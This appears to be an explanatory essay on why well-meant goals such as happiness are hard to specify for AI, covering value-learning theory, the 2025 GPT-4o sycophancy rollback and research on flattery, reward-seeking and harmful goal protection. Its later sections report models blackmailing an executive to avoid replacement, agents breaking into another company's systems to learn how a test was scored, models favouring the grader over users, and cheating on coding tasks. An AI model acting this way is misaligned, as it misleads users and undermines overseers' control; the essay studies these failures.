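A standard learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers then trained an assistant to predict the person's actions and goals separately and to plan with those predictions. A simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the house in 200 building actions. The person and the new assistant together completed about 80%, with the person taking only 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one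 case, the assistant built the walls too high, then lowered the rest after the player broke a single block.

These are good results, but the player knew exactly which house to build, and somebody who asks for happiness may have no such plan. The assistant also has to know how people express what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should conclude from one action depends on how the person chooses actions in general. For example, a broken block is a correction if the player breaks blocks deliberately, but it is little evidence of what the player wants if the player is clumsy.

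### What people would want if they knew more

People can also be wrong about what they want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*, as distinct from his decision.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to everybody. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had developed further together. It would act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the result could differ from a majority vote.

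Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI less confident:

- **Spread** means that the prediction is uncertain. Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** means that the wishes contradict each other. Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

Doubts about what people would want should weaken the case for doing something much more than the case for refraining from it. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for some reason we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

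Yudkowsky intended the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, and changed parts of the proposal within two days of writing it. Nobody has shown how to carry it out. Soares warns that an AI trying to find the moral arguments people would find most convincing might find ones that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Asking people whether an argument is valid wouldn't be a good check, because they would have to hear it first, and it might persuade them even if it was invalid.

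### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Learning what people want by observing their behaviour has a theoretical limit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

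A woman who keeps putting off a cancer screening may be acting sensibly because she doesn't want the test. She may want it but procrastinate, or have no preference and act out of habit. She may even want the test more than anything and consistently do the opposite of what she wants. An AI trying to help her would cancel the appointment if she didn't want the test, but drive her to the clinic if she wanted it and was procrastinating.

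Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof simply pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the AI can already predict everything they will do. Without further assumptions, the possible loss is also large. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

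Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

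A sensible explanation needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what people want would have to specify the size of every such bias. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity, so an AI can't use simplicity to work out whether people want to be cured of cancer or want to have it and are very bad at getting it.

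The simplicity argument is less certain than the theorem. It depends on measuring complexity in a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex.

Their solution is to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong. The AI can't get these from observation alone. Inverse reward design already makes one such assumption, that people are fairly good at writing goals. If β were −1 instead of 1 in the cancer example, the AI would assume that people tend to write the worse goal, and reading "cure cancer" would raise its estimate of the probability that the author wanted to save money to 90%.

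So an AI may still be able to learn what people want, despite the theorem. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that an AI could use too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest one such assumption, that much apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer.

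### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that an AI should try to learn preferences at all. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. A patient might choose the nearer of two hospitals because travelling is exhausting, or because a sister lives next door. The AI would need to know the reason to predict what the patient would want after moving house.

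Some preferences don't exist yet. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy and risking poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A single score can't represent this, because with any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often construct a preference only when they have to choose, by applying values such as honesty or beauty and then deciding, if they can, how to trade them off. A different context can lead to a different preference.

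One proposal is that an AI follow standards suited to its role, which everyone affected would negotiate and agree on. A cancer-research AI might follow the standards of a good medical researcher, including consent and ethical review. This would restore much of what "cure cancer" leaves out, without anyone having to calculate humanity's total preferences. But standards written for human researchers may have gaps that a much more capable AI could find. The proposal works best if the AI treats the standards as part of doing the job well, not as obstacles to a high score.

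### Don't language models already understand this?

The formal methods above have to start with a list of wishes that includes "cures, but only with consent". A language model will usually come up with that wish unprompted, because it has learned from so much human writing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. Thorstad asked what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and said its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently", without causing unnecessary harm.

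Thorstad concludes that nobody should simply assume a superintelligent AI would understand instructions so poorly that its goals would have to be hard-coded in a primitive form. He accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but he objects to inferring from this that an AI would disempower humanity, because that would require extremely wrong goals.

The test is a fair reply to anyone who expects a language model to read "cure cancer" as "cure cancer by any means". But it is weak evidence about what an AI would do, because it was one conversation in which Thorstad supplied the terrible plan and asked for an opinion of it. An AI searching for the fastest cure would have to reject such plans by itself, including ones that looked much less terrible. The AI Village agents failed to do this with their emails.

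Barnett made a more careful version of the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It separates three achievements that people often confuse:

1. An AI understands what people value.
2. People have a usable function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
3. An AI cares about that function and acts on it.

Barnett agrees that researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, always expected a superintelligence to achieve the first. But Barnett argues that they expected the second to be difficult, and that GPT-4 had shown it was easier than they thought, because people could ask the model whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer. Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares described the enchanted broom that floods a room as a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett suspects that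 MIRI expected AI to understand language only when its general abilities were already close to a human's, too late for that understanding to help.

In a later restatement, Barnett put more weight on behaviour, arguing that language models understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

By 2026, some people were arguing that getting human values into a machine had gone from impossible to tractable. A language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, and developers can then train it on examples or written principles until it mostly behaves as described. People who hold this view think every argument about AI risk from before about 2022 needs re-examining. They don't consider the problem solved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving, models sometimes fail without being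 tricked, and nobody has settled which values to choose.

### Knowing and being moved

The standard reply is that an AI can know what people meant without being motivated to do it. Soares compares this to how people regard contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to offspring, but people who learn this go on wanting what they wanted before and don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

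In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that doesn't save her. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information human values contain, and that it doesn't claim a superintelligence would find those values hard to understand or predict. The amount matters because all of that information has to get into what the AI wants, which is harder the more there is.

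This answers people who thought GPT-4 had refuted the essay by understanding the wish. It is less effective against Barnett, who was talking about the second achievement and had already granted that the third might be hard. But the second achievement is also less complete than it sounds, because a model can rate ordinary outcomes as well as an average person and still make one disastrous mistake that an optimiser could find, as in Cross and colleagues' railway example.

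The contraception analogy has weaknesses too. Nobody could tell early humans what natural selection favored, or correct them when they misunderstood, whereas developers train models on descriptions of what people want and reward them for acting accordingly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that such models will end up with alien motives, because their training begins with a vast amount of human writing. Barnett quotes Soares conceding that one possible reason to expect trouble, that the AI would have had very little exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models. Soares still thinks the hard part is making the AI care.

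Good answers to questions about tumours can't show that a model's understanding will still guide its actions when it devises the plans itself, when a bad plan would earn a higher reward, or when nobody is checking. They also can't show that its judgements stay reliable when a powerful optimiser searches for their mistakes. Optimists would have to show both to win the argument.

Pessimists would have to explain why a system that reliably does what people mean in ordinary work would stop doing so as it became more capable, and find signs of this in real systems. As Thorstad argues, they would also have to show that the resulting errors would be catastrophic, not just annoying. An analogy with evolution makes such a failure conceivable but doesn't establish how likely it is.

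### When there is no settled meaning to find

An AI can work out what someone meant only if they meant something definite. Soares thinks a "do what I mean" system might handle "cure cancer and then await instruction", which is definite enough. "Make me happy" often isn't, because the person may be torn between, say, a secure career and life as a musician. If they haven't decided, the AI can't discover their decision, however well it understands them.

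Yudkowsky thought an early AI shouldn't guess in cases like this, where people's wishes are too uncertain or contradictory. It should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely. An assistant can usually do better than shutting down by helping with whatever matters under either idea of happiness, such as the musician's health and savings, and suggesting ways to try things out.

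Trying out a career before choosing it can be valuable. If two careers are equally likely to be right, and the right one is worth 10 points and the wrong one 2, choosing now is worth 6 points on average. A trial year that reveals the right career but lowers the total by 1 point is worth 9. This advantage disappears if the trial reveals nothing, so the AI shouldn't keep people experimenting forever.

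The AI also shouldn't settle what a person wants by changing the person, as an AI rewarded for satisfying desires might. Soares notes that forbidding it to influence people won't work, because every question it asks influences them a little. Yudkowsky's rule that human friends shouldn't act on a guess about someone's deeper wishes if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees seems a good starting point. He didn't extend the rule to everything an extremely powerful AI might do, since he saw little difference between shooting someone and having an obedient genie kill them.

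Another problem arises when an AI serves several people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If a robot tries to maximise the group's total benefit, each person may gain by misleading it. Suppose a quiet evening is worth 6 to Ana and a party is worth 5 to Ben. The quiet evening gives the greater total benefit, but Ben can get his party by telling the robot that it is worth 10 to him. Fickinger and colleagues examine a game in which people must first show their preferences through real choices. To mislead the robot, a person then has to choose something worse for themselves, so they have less reason to do it. Results from voting theory imply that no method will remove the problem entirely.

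Even if everyone were honest, adding up their answers wouldn't settle whether happiness is pleasure, achievement or devotion to God, because a hedonist and a monk aren't measuring the same thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people agree on how each AI should behave without first agreeing on what is good. An assistant could then help the hedonist and the monk live as each of them chose. It would still need a shared rule for when their choices conflict, such as over how to raise a child they had together, and understanding both of them perfectly wouldn't provide one.

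## Checking what trained systems do with well-meant goals

A model's description of how it would pursue a goal is weaker evidence than its behaviour, because it can describe a decent plan after its developers have trained it to do something else. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about curing cancer, it refused to give anyone tumours. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of the same model because of how it responded to users.

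No developer has set a very powerful AI to maximise human happiness. The closest system in everyday use is a chatbot trained on its users' approval. As a measure of happiness, approval has the same weaknesses as smiles and survey answers.

### The flattering update

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, added these marks to the rewards used in training. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users when it should have disagreed or held back. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

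The update kept every value already in the objective. OpenAI still considered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a written guide to good behaviour that explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI believes the changes, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the frank reply wins by 10.5 to 9.5. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 14 to 13. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight on approval is above 0.75, and a developer might raise it past that point only to listen more to users.

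The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it partly measured thumbs-up marks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

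In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its later account is only an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

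### Do people really reward flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets that developers can use for training, in which people compared answers and picked the one they preferred. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the chance that people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the chance that they preferred the one that agreed less.

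| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

People slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, often because the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project about diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims. The results therefore depend a good deal on whom a developer asks, and how.

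Naming a well-meant value can also introduce flattery, even without human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to do this, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a grading rubric for each. Their instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

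They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained for the opposites. The difference had been 0.34 percentage points after ten steps and was still widening at the end. It was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. The effects are modest, and the researchers chose the values to find them. Twenty values picked at random gave mixed results.

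AI models flatter users more when they know something about them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This complicates the goal of making people happy, because an AI can't do that well without knowing something about them.

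Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the harmless-sounding goal of making an AI warmer. They took the AI's replies from 1,617 real conversations, rewrote them to sound warmer without changing the content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when they sounded sad and might most have wanted a warm reply.

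Two of the models did about as well as the originals, or better, when trained on the same conversations in a cold style. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for one small model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the training had not made the models worse.

### What happens to the users

Experiments that follow users for several weeks suggest that people's approval of a chatbot isn't a fair guide to whether it is good for them.

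Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those with the flattering one felt better after each conversation and found their AI more helpful and understanding.

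They also ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 rather than 5.70, although they spent no less time with others. Their friends probably compared badly with an AI that seemed to understand them effortlessly, because satisfaction fell most where the AI came closest to matching the people in a participant's life. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. But in another of the studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering AI. A developer who trained on that choice would favor the style that left people slightly less satisfied with their contact with others.

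The experiments on rats separated wanting something from liking it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for the same split in people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, that is, inclined to joke, claim feelings and take a personal interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

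In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with the colder ones. Developers mostly collect preferences from single conversations, which is when the relationship-seeking versions look best.

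An assistant may also make people lonelier without flattering them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly to get work done. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. Broader well-being didn't change. Some people said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI.

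Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers, but the result is a plausible example of an unmentioned value. An assistant can answer every question well and still remove a reason to talk to another person, and no rating of its answers would measure that loss.

### Scoring several goods at once

If approval is too narrow, a developer could score several human goods together. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) does this with a benchmark of 1,229 questions in seven areas: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial and material stability, and faith and spirituality. Language models help mark the answers, and the final score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores, calculated by multiplying them and taking the seventh root.

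Neglecting one area lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would have an average of 80 but a geometric mean of about 73. If it scored 0 in the seventh, its average would be 77 and its geometric mean 0. The best of the 28 models that Hilliard and co-authors tested scored 72 out of 100. Models were particularly weak on faith, character and meaning.

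The benchmark grades answers, so a high score doesn't show that anyone's life improved. The list of areas is also open to dispute, since someone without religious beliefs might not accept that a model should lose points in the area of faith.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring how AI systems affect people's lives across six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), using questionnaires and records of what people do. Its "Return on Flourishing" compares how people fare with an AI system to how they would have fared without it, then weighs the difference against the resources, risks and missed opportunities involved. The paper also calls for safeguards to stop gains in one dimension, or for one group, from hiding serious losses elsewhere.

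A geometric mean alone wouldn't provide such a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot raises a user's emotional score from 5 to 9 and lowers the relational score from 6 to 4. The average rises from 5.5 to 6.5, and the geometric mean from about 5.5 to 6. A rule that no score may fall below 5 would reject the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues haven't calibrated any weights, and they say their framework is not a ready-made reward function.

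Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, are even warier of a single score. They argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their similar list covers health of body and mind, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. But they don't add the items up, because what makes a good life varies between cultures and people. They warn against treating well-being as one objective to maximise instead of "a domain in which persons author their own lives". A system that maximised it could push everybody towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. They would rather let users and communities decide what a system should help them with.

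The warning also applies to a score with many parts. If someone combines seven numbers into one and tells an AI to raise it, the AI again has a single quantity to maximise, and anything outside the seven areas is left out of the score, like the missing values in the earlier model. Such scores seem much safer as a check on a system than as its target.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode that developers optimise for users' long-term well-being, using later outcomes such as regret and progress towards personal goals. Users would choose whether the AI simply carried out requests, thought problems through with them or challenged them, and could always overrule it. Long-term well-being would be a better objective than a thumbs-up, but much harder to train on. If somebody leaves a job and regrets it six months later, it is difficult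 to tell which of the AI's several hundred replies contributed.

### Working for the score

Training on even a well-designed score may produce a model that optimizes for the score instead of what it measures. Nobody can tell the difference in ordinary use, because the same answer satisfies both the grader and the user.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models try to please their grader or their users and developers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. If a model believed that its grader liked long answers and its users liked short ones, for instance, the length of its answers would indicate whom it was trying to please. Later versions were more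 likely to do what they believed the grader wanted. The run included no safety training, so the result is evidence of what reinforcement learning does alone, and released models may behave better.

During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

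Wording the goal better does little to fix this. A person who asks such a model for kindness may get whatever the model predicts a grader would reward.

### Harming others to protect a goal

Some models have taken harmful actions to protect a goal they were given. In earlier safety tests, for example, models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, makes such decisions.

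They first asked it to compare goals in pairs (which would be worse to lose?) and harms in pairs (which would be worse to do?). From its answers they gave every goal an importance score and every harm a severity score. Then they combined goals with harms. In each case the model could protect the goal only by doing the harm, or refuse and lose the goal. Its choices roughly followed a simple rule:

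log-odds of choosing harm ≈ a + b·(importance of the goal) − c·(severity of the harm).

The rule explained more than half of the variation in cases the researchers had held back. If, for example, a is 0, b and c are both 1, and the harm has severity 3, then a goal of importance 1 gives a 12% chance of choosing harm, importance 3 gives 50%, and importance 5 gives 88%. Under a rule like this, a sufficiently important goal can outweigh any harm.

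That is bad news for well-meant goals, which tend to be important. The two goals that Jaipersaud and Creager took from earlier safety tests scored near the middle of the importance scale. A model told to cure cancer might be more likely to do harm than those tests suggest, though this depends on how highly it rates the goal's importance.

The finding comes from a single model, and the simplest version of the test forced it to pick one of two answers. Adding a fictional setting made it more inclined to refuse. It also did less harm when it had to discover the conflict by reading through a simulated mailbox, but mostly because it never reached a decision. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate of harm into how often the model reaches a decision and how often that decision is harmful. A 5% rate could mean that it always decides and chooses harm one time in twenty, or that it decides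 one time in ten and chooses harm in half of those cases. In the second case, a more capable model that reached more decisions could do much more harm.

### Evidence that points the other way

Training for good behaviour can also improve behaviour beyond what its designers specified. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen traits, including honesty about uncertainty, openness to correction and protection of human agency. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded these traits. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

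In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a big improvement but still not a good score.

These results are evidence against the simplest account of missing values, in which an AI sacrifices whatever its objective doesn't mention. In the stricter test, the training didn't mention cheating at programming, yet the model cheated less. Perhaps models learn good traits together because those traits so often occur together in human writing. But the evaluations didn't include a powerful search for the model's worst mistakes, so they don't establish what would happen under much greater optimisation pressure.

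In the more famous counterexample, an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, without causing the disaster in a thought experiment credited to Minsky. The machine in that thought experiment is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the Earth into computers to help it do so. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

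So an AI can reach one of the hardest goals anyone has set without doing what Minsky feared. Part of the reason is that the goal was exact, so the result could be checked in a way that happiness can't be. A faulty proof fails the check, so flattery and other tricks are useless. People have to make sure that the theorem is stated correctly, but they don't have to read 17 million lines.

But Lean doesn't check how anyone found the proof, so a machine that had seized every computer on Earth could have submitted the same file and passed. Minsky's story is about the means a machine uses, and here ordinary means were enough. Alpöge also guided much of the approach, and Claude's training had presumably given it aims besides proving theorems. The success is therefore decent evidence about present systems working with people, but much weaker evidence about a single-minded optimiser.

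The task also ended, which nobody could have guaranteed in advance. If the hypothesis had been impossible to prove or disprove, the search would have gone on until somebody called it off. The same is always true of an AI trying to make people happy, because that goal has no natural end.

### Signs that a goal is being met only in letter

A reviewer can rarely watch everything a system does, but several of these cases suggest where to look.

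- The system counts its own actions and nobody counts the results. The AI Village agents, for instance, counted the emails they had sent and not the people who were glad to get them.
- It does well only on measures that resemble its reward. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering update, while testers who simply talked to it had doubts. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over doubts like these even when the numbers look good.
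- It helps less when helping and pleasing come apart. A reviewer can ask the same question twice, once as a user who is right and once as a user who is wrong, and see whether the system agrees both times. It is worth repeating this with a user who sounds upset.
- People use it more and get less out of it. This takes weeks to show up, so somebody has to go back and ask about regrets, friendships and progress towards the things users said they wanted. Anderson and colleagues would also look at people outside the conversation, such as the partner in a quarrel that the chatbot took sides in.
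- It behaves differently when it believes that the grader and the user want different things.
- It rarely does harm, but it rarely gets as far as having to choose.

None of these signs is proof. A useful system can perform badly for a week, and people sometimes regret good advice. The signs also lose their value if developers train on them. A model rewarded when users have little regret after six weeks might learn to give better advice, or it might learn to convince people that they have nothing to regret. A reviewer would then need another measure that had not been used in training.
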